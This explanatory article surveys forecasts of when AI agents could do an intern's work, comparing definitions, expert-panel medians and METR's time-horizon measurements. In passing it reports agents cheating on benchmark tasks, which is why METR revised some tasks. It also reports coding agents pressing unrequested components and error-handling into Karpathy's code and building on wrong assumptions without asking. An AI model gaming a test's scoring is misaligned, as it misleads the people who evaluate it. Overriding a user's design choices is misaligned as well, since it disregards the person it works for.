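# When AI agents could work like interns: the estimates and what they assume

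## What it means for an AI agent to work like an intern

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how texts tend to continue, and can then write answers, plans or computer code. A language-model agent is such a model given a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a way to run code. It takes one action after another until it reaches the goal or stops without reaching it. The people who build and study these agents often describe the one they are waiting for as a coworker, a remote worker or an intern. An intern-level agent is, loosely, one that a manager could delegate work to as she would to a trainee. Estimates of when it will arrive range from "already here" to decades away, and the people who give them often have quite different kinds of worker in mind.

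Suppose a manager at an AI company has a three-day job to delegate. A small model her team trains has started to score worse on a coding test, and she suspects one of three recent changes to the training data. She asks an AI agent to undo the changes one at a time, retrain the model each time, and tell her by Thursday which change caused the drop. The agent's language model reads the request and a list of the tools it may use, then writes a plan and a first command, such as one to open the training settings. An ordinary program runs the command and appends the output to the text. The model reads the longer text and writes the next command, and this repeats for perhaps several hundred rounds. Along the way, the agent launches the training runs, finds that one has crashed and restarts it, repeats the decisive run to rule out luck, and finally writes a page of results.

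The model's knowledge from before Monday is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights normally stay fixed once a company has put a model into use, so the three days of work don't change them. The agent holds whatever it learns during the job in its context window, the text that the model can take into account at one time. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, compared the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago and the window to working memory. Patel gave rough figures for the difference. A version of Meta's Llama 3 model has about 0.07 bits of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word) of its training text, while each token in the window takes up about 320 kilobytes.

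Context windows grew from about 2,000 tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 to more than a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by June 2024, according to *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of Situational Awareness, a book-length essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. He assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. At that rate, three eight-hour days of thinking come to 144,000 tokens, which would fit comfortably in the larger window. But the code, the logs and the output of every command also go into the window and can fill it long before the thinking does. Text that drops out is lost unless the agent has stored it elsewhere, in a file or a summary.

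Reinforcement learning is a form of training in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader (often another program) scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It works badly when scores are rare. Karpathy told Patel that in Universe, an early OpenAI project, he tried to train an agent to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent had no underlying language model, and pressing keys and clicking haphazardly earned it too few rewards to learn anything. Developers now start from a language model, which succeeds often enough for training to improve it. Long tasks cause a milder form of the same problem, because a single score may take hours to obtain.

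### Four workers under similar names

The oldest relevant target is the "drop-in remote worker". In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner used the phrase for an agent that joins a company, is onboarded like a new hire, messages colleagues, uses the company's software, and can work independently for weeks before returning a finished project. He expected something like it by 2027, on assumptions that Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, thought needed much more scrutiny. The idea predates Aschenbrenner's essay. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a "virtual human" as a model that could do the range of things a human worker can do remotely, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly.

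Patel's (2025) own target is a worker who learns the job. In a June 2025 essay, he imagined hiring an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would by then. He gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job this well.

Karpathy told Patel to think of "an employee or an intern that you would hire to work with you", and then to ask when one would prefer to give that person's work to an agent. In October 2025 he said nobody could do that yet, because agents lacked intelligence, computer use and lasting memory, among other things. He guessed it would take about a decade.

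OpenAI set itself a narrower goal in the same month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a livestream that the company might plausibly have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). On 6 September 2026, the company announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the goal by its own measurements. It defines a "research intern" as a system that does "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including some, but not necessarily all, tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

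| | Drop-in remote worker (Aschenbrenner, June 2024) | Worker who learns the job (Patel, June 2025) | Intern one would hire (Karpathy, October 2025) | Research intern (OpenAI, September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of work | Nearly any job that people can do remotely | Any white-collar job | The work of an employee or intern; no field named | AI research |
| Length of task | Weeks | Not stated; the test comes after six months in the job | Not stated | Up to a few days of a skilled researcher's time, for some tasks |
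| How well specified | Loosely: a big project, with background from documents and colleagues | Loosely: high-level feedback and unspoken preferences | Not stated | Well-defined |
| Supervision | Independent for weeks at a time | What a human employee would get | What an employee or intern would get | Human direction; people set priorities and judge results |
| Reliability | No rate given; corrects its own errors | No rate given; as useful as a human after the same time | No rate given; good enough to be preferred to a person | No rate in the definition |
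| Learning on the job | Takes in the company's background, as a new hire does | The heart of the target: as easily and quickly as a human | Required: told something once, it remembers | Not required |

The reliability row is the weakest of the six because none of these sources specifies a success rate. An agent that gets the three-day job right half the time is worth much less than one that gets it right 99 times in 100.

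Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used a language model to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and found that people could do around 34% of them entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. The drop-in worker would have to cover most of these remote tasks, of which AI research is only a small part.

The word "intern" is also imprecise. OpenAI compares its system with a skilled researcher, a higher standard than most trainees meet, yet the system needs a trainee's supervision. OpenAI found that a person had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Karpathy mentions employees and interns together, and his test is whether one would choose the agent over the person, a question few managers ask about an intern.

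Even the word "agent" had two meanings. The programmer Simon Willison had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" one day before he came across Karpathy's remark that it would be the decade of agents, but the two agreed more than these slogans suggest. Willison (2025) meant a model that runs tools in a loop, and coding agents of that kind already existed and were very good. He wrote that an agent that keeps learning and can replace a human employee was definitely not coming in 2025.

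### The three-day job again

Suppose the manager's agent does well, except that on Tuesday she notices it is scoring the retrained models on an outdated version of the coding test. She tells it, it repeats the scoring, and on Thursday she has the right answer. This is the sort of task OpenAI has in mind, because it was research, she defined it clearly and directed the work, and it would have taken a skilled researcher three days. An agent that can do a fair number of such tasks meets the definition of a research intern.

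A month later the scores drop again, and she starts a new session. The agent uses the outdated test again because her correction was in the earlier session's context window, which no longer exists. She can put the correction in a file that the agent reads at the start of every job, and this works for a single fact. But a file is a much poorer way to pass on the many small judgements that a human assistant would have learned by the autumn, so the agent fails to meet Patel's target.

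It also fails as a drop-in worker, because the manager had already done part of the job by narrowing the causes to three and explaining how to test them. She would have written to a drop-in worker only that the scores were down and that she wanted to know why. The worker would have asked the colleague who prepared the data, found the outdated test by reading the team's messages, and kept working for weeks if the cause was harder to find. The same system should also be able to do a job in the accounts department.

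Karpathy's test gives a less clear result. She may well prefer the agent to an intern for this one assignment. But to choose between them for the whole job, she would also have to consider the rest of the week, including the purchasing website the agent can't navigate and the things she has to tell it again every Monday. If those take more of her time than the agent saves, she hires the intern. So someone who calls the system an intern and someone who says AI interns are years away could both be describing this agent accurately.

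### How to read a date

Most forecasts in this field are medians, the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Patel's 2032 is a median, and he calls his probability distributions "super wide". He argues that the computing power used to train the leading models has grown more than fourfold a year but cannot keep growing that fast after this decade, so the chance of a breakthrough in any given year should fall after 2030. His median is therefore compatible with both a real chance of drastic change by 2028 and a fairly normal world into the 2040s.

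Two medians are comparable only if they refer to the same event. A writer of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, compared his forecasts with Patel's in a reply to him. Patel's median was 2028 for a second target, an agent that does a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices by email, as well as a competent manager could in a week. The *AI 2027* writer roughly matched that to his own milestone of a superhuman coder, which he expected in early 2028, so the two hardly differed on that target. They disagreed seriously about learning on the job, which Patel put at 2032 and the *AI 2027* writer at the end of 2028.

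Forecasters sometimes disagree widely even when they share a definition. In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Habryka asked three forecasters when AI would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years (roughly 2027), Cotra gave 13 (roughly 2036), and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, gave 40 (roughly 2063).

Erdil's 40 years also hides a conditional forecast, one that holds only if something else is true. He told Habryka's panel that he gave a 50% chance to the view that growth in computing power largely determines AI progress. If that view was right, his dates would more or less match Cotra's; if it was wrong, they would be substantially longer. His overall probability of arrival within *t* years is then

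P(*t*) = 0.5 × P(*t*, if the view is right) + 0.5 × P(*t*, if it is wrong).

At 13 years, the first term alone is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. For the total to reach 50% only at year 40, the two conditional probabilities must add up to 1 by then. For example, they could be 80% if the view is right and 20% if it is wrong (both figures are invented for illustration). This reasoning therefore gives at least a 25% chance to the first 13 years, which the 40-year figure alone doesn't show.

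Other forecasts are explicitly conditional, but readers tend to overlook the condition. Patel expected less than a quarter of white-collar employment to disappear if AI progress stopped completely in mid-2025. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks should be automated within five years even after such a halt. Progress continued, so nobody can check either claim directly.

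Some forecasts are about what an agent can do, and others are about whether anybody employs it. Habryka's question was about ability. Altman made a forecast about employment when he wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, a line quoted in Every's *What Happens When AI Joins the Org Chart?* (2025). Either can come true without the other. Patel still paid a person to tidy up his transcripts in 2025, although a model could technically do it, because the model would not learn his taste. Firms can also employ an agent whether or not it would pass any of the four tests in the table. By April 2026 small firms were subscribing to an "AI employee" called Junior, according to The Star's *Meet the new AI coworker who won't stop snitching to your boss* (2026). A Japanese tax-technology company gave it research and regulatory monitoring, and its chief executive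 spoke of deciding what Junior may touch and supervising its work.

The usual assumption is that companies start using AI some time after it becomes able to do the work. Cotra told Habryka's panel that the products of 2023 were about what she had naively pictured for 2021. Aschenbrenner expected this lag to shrink once agents could serve as drop-in workers. In Situational Awareness, he argued that companies have to rebuild their routines around weaker agents, while a drop-in worker fits into existing routines, so firms might skip much of the intermediate stage and adopt drop-in workers quickly. If he is right, slow adoption of current agents is poor evidence about how fast firms would adopt better ones.

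## Estimating from experience: Karpathy's decade and the expert panels

In October 2025, Karpathy estimated that an agent one would hire as an intern was about a decade away. He told Patel fairly openly that he based this on his own years in the field. Some forecasters instead fit a curve to past results and extend it.

Karpathy started by asking why nobody hands an intern's work to Claude or Codex, the agents from Anthropic and OpenAI that he used every day. He found them short of intelligence, multimodality (handling images, sound and other input besides text), computer use (operating ordinary software through the screen) and continual learning (retaining what they learn from one session to the next). He called these problems tractable but difficult.

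Patel could see the same gaps but had no sense of whether continual learning, for example, would take five, ten or fifty years. Karpathy replied that he had a general intuition from about 15 years of watching people in AI make predictions and seeing how they turned out. "If I just average it out," he said, "it just feels like a decade to me."

He gave no time for any single gap and no range around the ten years. Giving one date for the whole list matters more than it may seem, because the agent has to wait for the slowest gap. Suppose that four gaps close independently of each other, each with the same constant chance of closing in any given year. (These assumptions are invented for illustration; Karpathy made no such calculation.) For even odds that all four have closed by year ten, each one needs a probability *p* of closing by then such that

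*p*⁴ = 0.5, which gives *p* ≈ 0.84.

A gap with an 84% chance of closing within ten years has even odds of closing within about 3.8 years. So someone could give every gap on the list even odds of closing within about four years and still arrive at Karpathy's decade for closing them all. The gaps probably aren't independent, though, since a better model tends to help with several at once, and that would bring forward the date by which all of them close.

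### The history behind the average

Karpathy counts two or three times in his 15 years in AI when the whole field changed direction. He began near Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, when neural networks were a niche subject. After AlexNet, an image-recognition network, nearly everyone began training them, though still one network per task. From about 2013, researchers began using reinforcement learning to train agents on Atari and other games. Karpathy told Patel that this was a misstep, which OpenAI made too. He wanted something like an accountant, and he couldn't see how playing games would lead to one. His web-page agent in the Universe project was aimed at the right kind of work but came years too early.

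Karpathy concluded that people keep trying to build complete agents before they have built the parts those agents need. Language models supplied one large part, but in October 2025 he thought some others might still be missing. His five years leading Tesla's self-driving work also made him more cautious, because good demonstrations came long before dependable cars.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, accepted this history but drew the more hopeful lesson that once the groundwork exists, new capabilities tend to arrive quickly and with little extra work. This is a fair point against the averaging, because the game-playing agents and the web-page agent failed for lack of something that developers now have. Their failure is therefore weak evidence about how long the remaining work will take.

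Karpathy's decade also assumes that the field will change about as much in the next ten years as it did in the last ten, which is how he reasoned when Patel asked what AI would look like in 2035. In 2015 the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, did not exist, but researchers were already training large neural networks by the same basic procedure as today. He had also rebuilt a network for reading handwritten digits that Yann LeCun published in 1989. Updating it with algorithms from the following 33 years halved its error rate. To reduce the error rate further, he needed ten times the training data and much longer training. He concluded that data, hardware, software and algorithms all have to improve together, and that no single one accounts for most of the progress.

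Zvi suspected this was the real disagreement. He doubted that everything has to improve at once, since a developer can compensate for an old network design with more computing power and better data. Above all, he rejected the steady pace, because investment had grown hugely and AI was already speeding up AI research. He found it "rather crazy" to expect the decade after 2025 to resemble the one before it. Karpathy's exercise with the 1989 network shows which ingredients produced past progress, but not how fast people will supply them now that budgets are so much larger.

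### A decade until what?

Zvi also objected that a decade "seems like an eternity" for a useful agent. He thought the main obstacles outside coding were missing context and trouble with particular tasks such as computer use, and many of these seemed quickly solvable if someone put in the work. Ten years to full AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most cognitive work) seemed slow to him "but less crazy". He wondered whether Karpathy was in effect requiring an agent to be an AGI before it counted.

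The interview gives some support to that suspicion. Patel published it under a title about AGI, but in the opening exchange Karpathy gave the decade as his estimate for an agent that works like an employee or intern. By Karpathy's definition, as Zvi reports it, an AGI can do any economically valuable task at human performance or better. No intern can do that, and firms hire interns because they are useful for some of the work and get better at it. If Karpathy meant an agent like that, his target was well below AGI, and ten years is a surprisingly long time to reach it. If he meant an agent that has all the abilities of a human employee and could do any office job, the two targets are nearly the same and the estimate seems much less surprising.

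### The evidence from nanochat

Besides intuition, Karpathy had recent experience with coding agents. In autumn 2025 he spent a little more than a month writing nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every stage of building a small imitation of ChatGPT. He had expected to use coding agents, but they helped very little.

His main example comes from the way nanochat trains its model on eight chips at once. Each chip calculates its own proposed adjustments to the weights (the gradients), and the chips have to combine these before the model changes. Most programmers do this with a ready-made component called Distributed Data Parallel. Karpathy didn't need it, so he wrote his own synchronisation routine inside the part of the program that updates the weights. The agents kept treating the missing component as a mistake and urging him to use it. They also added error-handling that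 he didn't want, called outdated functions, and made the code longer and more complicated. He could have cleaned up after them, but he told Patel that the result was "not net useful".

Patel found this odd because many of nanochat's techniques come from published papers. Karpathy answered that the models have learned these techniques but can't fully fit them into somebody else's code and its particular assumptions.

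The agents did help Karpathy with two tasks. One was a routine report, where mistakes hardly mattered. The other was rewriting a component in Rust, a programming language he was still learning. He already had a working version in another language that he understood completely, and tests to compare the two. So the agents did well where the internet is full of similar code, or where an existing version and tests defined success, and badly where he had deliberately departed from common practice.

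This affects the forecast dates, as Patel noticed. In the fastest forecasts, AI takes over AI research, which means writing code that nobody has written before. Karpathy agreed that this was why his timelines were "a bit longer".

Nanochat is limited evidence because it was one unusual project by one exceptionally skilled programmer. Zvi had run into the same stubbornness in language models and accepted the episode as relevant evidence for longer timelines, but he presumed that Karpathy's standards were very high and his problems unusually ill-suited to the models. Karpathy could also learn from a month of work on nanochat how good the agents of autumn 2025 were, but not how fast they were improving, so his estimate of a decade still depends on the assumption about pace.

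### The winter of 2025–26

The agents improved much faster than Karpathy had seemed to expect. In November 2025 he wrote about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents. In December agents wrote about 80%, according to his notes quoted in The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). He called it the biggest change to his way of working in about two decades of programming. A month later, on 26 February 2026, he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with a number of caveats, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced.

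His example that month was a dashboard to analyse video from his home cameras. According to NewsX's *Who is Andrej Karpathy?* (2026), the agent logged in to a server, downloaded and tested an AI model, built a web page and wrote a report. When it hit errors, it looked up solutions and carried on. The job took about 30 minutes, and Karpathy did not step in. In a post reported in The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* (2026), he said the job would have filled his weekend three months earlier.

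Karpathy's caveats are as important as his main claim. In the January notes, he warned anyone whose code matters to watch the agents "like a hawk". Their mistakes had shifted from simple slips to the subtler errors a hasty junior programmer makes. They made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, didn't ask for clarification when confused, and didn't object when they should have. They would write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, then cut them down as soon as he asked. In February he still listed direction, judgement, taste and oversight among the things people had to supply.

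Karpathy wrote in January that the agents' intelligence suddenly felt well ahead of everything around it, such as the tools, the integrations with other software and the habits of organisations. Intelligence had been the first gap on his October list, and he evidently thought that much of it had closed for coding. He reported no comparable jump in computer use or continual learning, which were also on the list.

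Others described the episode as a complete reversal. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, describes a move from "slop" to "alien tools" within two months. That is right about coding agents but too strong about the decade estimate, which Karpathy neither withdrew nor repeated in any of his reported statements of 2026. The closest he came to withdrawing it was a post of 6 March, quoted by NewsX, in which he remarked that "this is what post-agi feels like" and that he hadn't touched anything. The post reads as a quip about one piece of work rather than a new forecast.

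Karpathy's latest reported comments, from October 2026, are about how unevenly the benefits of AI agents have spread, and again don't mention his ten-year estimate. Business Today's *Only 5,000 people have access to AI agents* quotes him as saying that most professionals "still see only a modest uplift", while a very small group experiences "the vertigo of the curve going vertical". For that group, he suggested, agents can finish in weeks what used to take experienced specialists years. He worried that people could no longer check the output fast enough.

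The dates suggest that a change of employer does not explain Karpathy's change of mind. He left OpenAI in 2024 to found Eureka Labs, an education start-up, which was still his company when he gave the interview and wrote the posts of January to March. He announced his move to Anthropic on 19 May 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026). He joined the team that does the first and largest stage of training, to build a group that uses Claude to speed up that research. His experience with nanochat had led him to think agents were worst at similar work. However, he made his remarks of October 2026 as an employee of a company that sells agents.

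Under the test Karpathy set in October 2025, he preferred the agent for most of his programming by December. He doesn't say in his posts whether he would prefer it for the rest of an intern's job.

### What the panels were asked

A survey of many forecasters does not depend on one person's experience. The largest regular one on AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, members of the public, and superforecasters (people whose forecasts were accurate in earlier tournaments). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results for 20 April to 11 May 2026.

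The question closest to an intern's work was when an AI model will succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. The Institute took the measure from METR, a research organisation that tests agents on tasks of known length. METR reports an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in a skilled human's time, that the agent completes at a stated success rate.

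An agent could pass this test and still make a poor intern, even though many interns get assignments that take about eight hours, or one working day. The test covers only software tasks, and the agent would not have to remember a manager's instructions from one day to the next or get answers from busy colleagues. An 80% success rate also means that one assignment in five fails, perhaps without anyone noticing.

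The Institute also asked the same panel about AGI, setting the bar far above an intern. The system would have to outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

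Without the condition, the median is later. Treating the experts' medians as one person's views gives a 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, chance of AGI by 2050. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional probability must be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057.

On most readings, an intern-level agent is harder to build than one that passes the eight-hour test and easier than this AGI, so the experts' forecasts imply a date between 2030 and the 2050s. Karpathy's decade falls well within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any other estimate would too.

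The AGI question is also odd because it concerns what most panellists will agree on, which may not be what is true. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticised an earlier question from the same panel because a forecast of other people's opinions is easily reported as the probability of the event. Such questions can be useful, since people are sometimes more candid about what others think than about their own views. But a panel could be slow or quick to agree that AGI exists, which would shift the date.

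Other well-known forecasts concern abilities less like an intern's. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, resolves its main question on general AI with a list of tests that includes a long adversarial conversation, assembling a model car, exam questions and programming problems. A system could fail the car test and still be an excellent office assistant, or pass every test and still be unable to do a job for a week. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who have published at the leading AI conferences, has asked about individual achievements. In its December 2024 survey, the median estimate from more than 1,000 researchers was that AI would solve a major unsolved mathematical problem in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

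The wording of such questions can move the answer by many years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These famous problems each carry a million-dollar prize, and are about as hard as the ones AI Impacts had in mind. The panel surveyed different people some months later, but counting help as well as solutions probably explains part of the gap. Murphy and colleagues also found that only about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all agreed.

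### How earlier forecasts turned out

A number of the panels' shorter forecasts have come due, or have already been overtaken.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts), in 2022 | Achieved in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute (2025) |
| Best score in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 14% (median expert), in late 2025 | 33% soon after the survey closed | Forecasting Research Institute |
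| Longest time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 (superforecasters), 3 (public), in spring 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of the first rank in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher), in December 2024 | Claimed in September 2026, not yet validated | Todd |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | Todd |
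| Share of work tasks done with AI help at the end of 2025 | About 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% | Todd |

Every error in the table is in the same direction. The third row is the most striking because the panel was forecasting only eight months ahead. When the survey opened, the best agent had a time horizon of 1.5 hours at 80% success. Before it closed, METR had added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, whose time horizon already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and nearly reached the other two medians. It was less than one and a half doublings short of eight hours, so the experts' estimate of 2030 looks late unless progress slows sharply.

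The programming result needs caution because the test had only 15 problems, as a note in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* points out. Before the survey, four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five, but only two of these were new, so the improvement was smaller than a comparison of single scores suggests. The Institute still concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress, and it had seen the same error on three older benchmarks.

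Todd had argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the verdict in his title favors his own side of the debate. But he also reports his own misses. He had forecast that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, would be 32% by the end of 2026, and the best system reached 94% by September. He blames two mistakes. He had set his forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and he had treated equal percentage-point gains in test scores as equally hard, when a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%. By his account, the leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate the pace of progress, and only mildly, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

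The forecasters did better on the wider economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and there has been none. This makes it hard to correct the panels by simply moving all their dates earlier. That correction seems reasonable for the eight-hour question, since they have repeatedly got that kind of question wrong. But whether an agent is at intern level depends partly on test scores and partly on whether an office can use it, and the record gives much less reason to think the panels' forecasts are too slow on the second part.

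Knowledge of the subject didn't give the experts much of an edge either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Pooling forecasts can't remove an error that nearly all the forecasters share, and in 2022 both groups gave AI less than a one-in-ten chance of the Olympiad result.

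Panels also change their minds slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, on a scale that ends at 10, between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the same period in which Karpathy drastically changed how he worked. Some of that steadiness is sensible, because one winter of progress in coding agents is weak evidence about the whole economy in 2040. But a panel's median may reflect old impressions for some time after the tools have changed.

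Karpathy's kind of judgement is better at noticing such changes. He uses the agents all day, could say exactly what was wrong with them in October, and could tell within weeks that much of it had stopped being true. His ten-year estimate is the weaker part of what he told Patel. His fifteen years of experience included only two or three upheavals, which are too few to calibrate a ten-year forecast. He also gave one date for the whole list of gaps, so the forecast is hard to test until the last one closes. The winter of 2025–26 brought the biggest change he had seen in two decades of programming. If he had dated the gaps separately, it would have tested his date for intelligence, at least in coding.

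## Extrapolating the length of tasks agents can finish

Instead of relying on intuition, forecasters can plot what agents have managed so far and extend the line. Most who do this use METR's line. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes this remark and criticises the reliance on METR's test.

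Ordinary tests are poorly suited to extrapolation because models soon get nearly everything right on an old test, and, as *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out, nobody can forecast scores on a test that hasn't been written yet. METR gets around this by putting every task on one scale, the time a skilled person needs for it. GPT-2, which could barely produce a coherent paragraph in 2019, then fits on the same chart as a 2025 model that writes complex programs. METR also chose time because agents seemed to have more trouble stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step, according to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

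### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the original version of this work, starts with a collection of 170 tasks, mostly from programming, cybersecurity and AI research. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to write code for graphics chips that makes a tool for testing trading strategies thirty times as fast. A program scores every attempt, so each task needs a definite standard of success.

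METR then timed people on most of the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average and collected more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give two hours rather than two and a half. For 21 tasks, researchers estimated the length instead.

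Next, each agent attempted each task about eight times, and METR recorded every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fitted a curve for each agent that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)).

Here *p* is the predicted chance of success and *t* is the time a person needs. METR chooses the *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the agent's time horizon. *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

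An agent with a time horizon of two hours and a *β* of 0.86, using natural logarithms, has a predicted success rate of 80% on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one. This *β* matches Kwa and colleagues' finding that agents' horizons at 80% success are roughly a fifth as long as their horizons at 50% success.

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's time horizon against its release date and draws the best-fitting straight line through the points. A straight line on this chart means the horizon multiplies by the same factor every year, and its slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

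The result measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the length of time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page where the organisation posts new measurements. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks rather than one long task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

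A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks of a given length, so the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's original series. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A manager who knew which tasks the agent could reliably do would get much better results than the average suggests.

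### The measurements so far

GPT-2's time horizon in 2019 was two seconds. By early 2025 the best models had horizons of one to two hours. In January 2026 METR (2026) published a revised series, Time Horizon 1.1, based on 228 tasks instead of 170. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong, or an agent could easily cheat.

| Model | Release | Original time horizon, minutes | Revised time horizon, minutes (confidence interval) |
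|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 (170–729) |

The revision lowered the estimates for the oldest models in the table and raised those for the newest, which made the trend line steeper. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, which would mean that part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test.

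In March 2026, METR corrected another mistake, in its curve-fitting, which lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The error has little effect on the extrapolation, because if horizons double every four months, they grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in about six weeks.

Later gains were much larger than such corrections. METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In March, METR tested an early version of Mythos and estimated at least 16 hours. The increase from o3's 121 minutes in April 2025 to 16 hours eleven months later is almost exactly three doublings, or one every three and a half to four months.

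In August, METR's page still listed no model newer than Mythos. METR published a large update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

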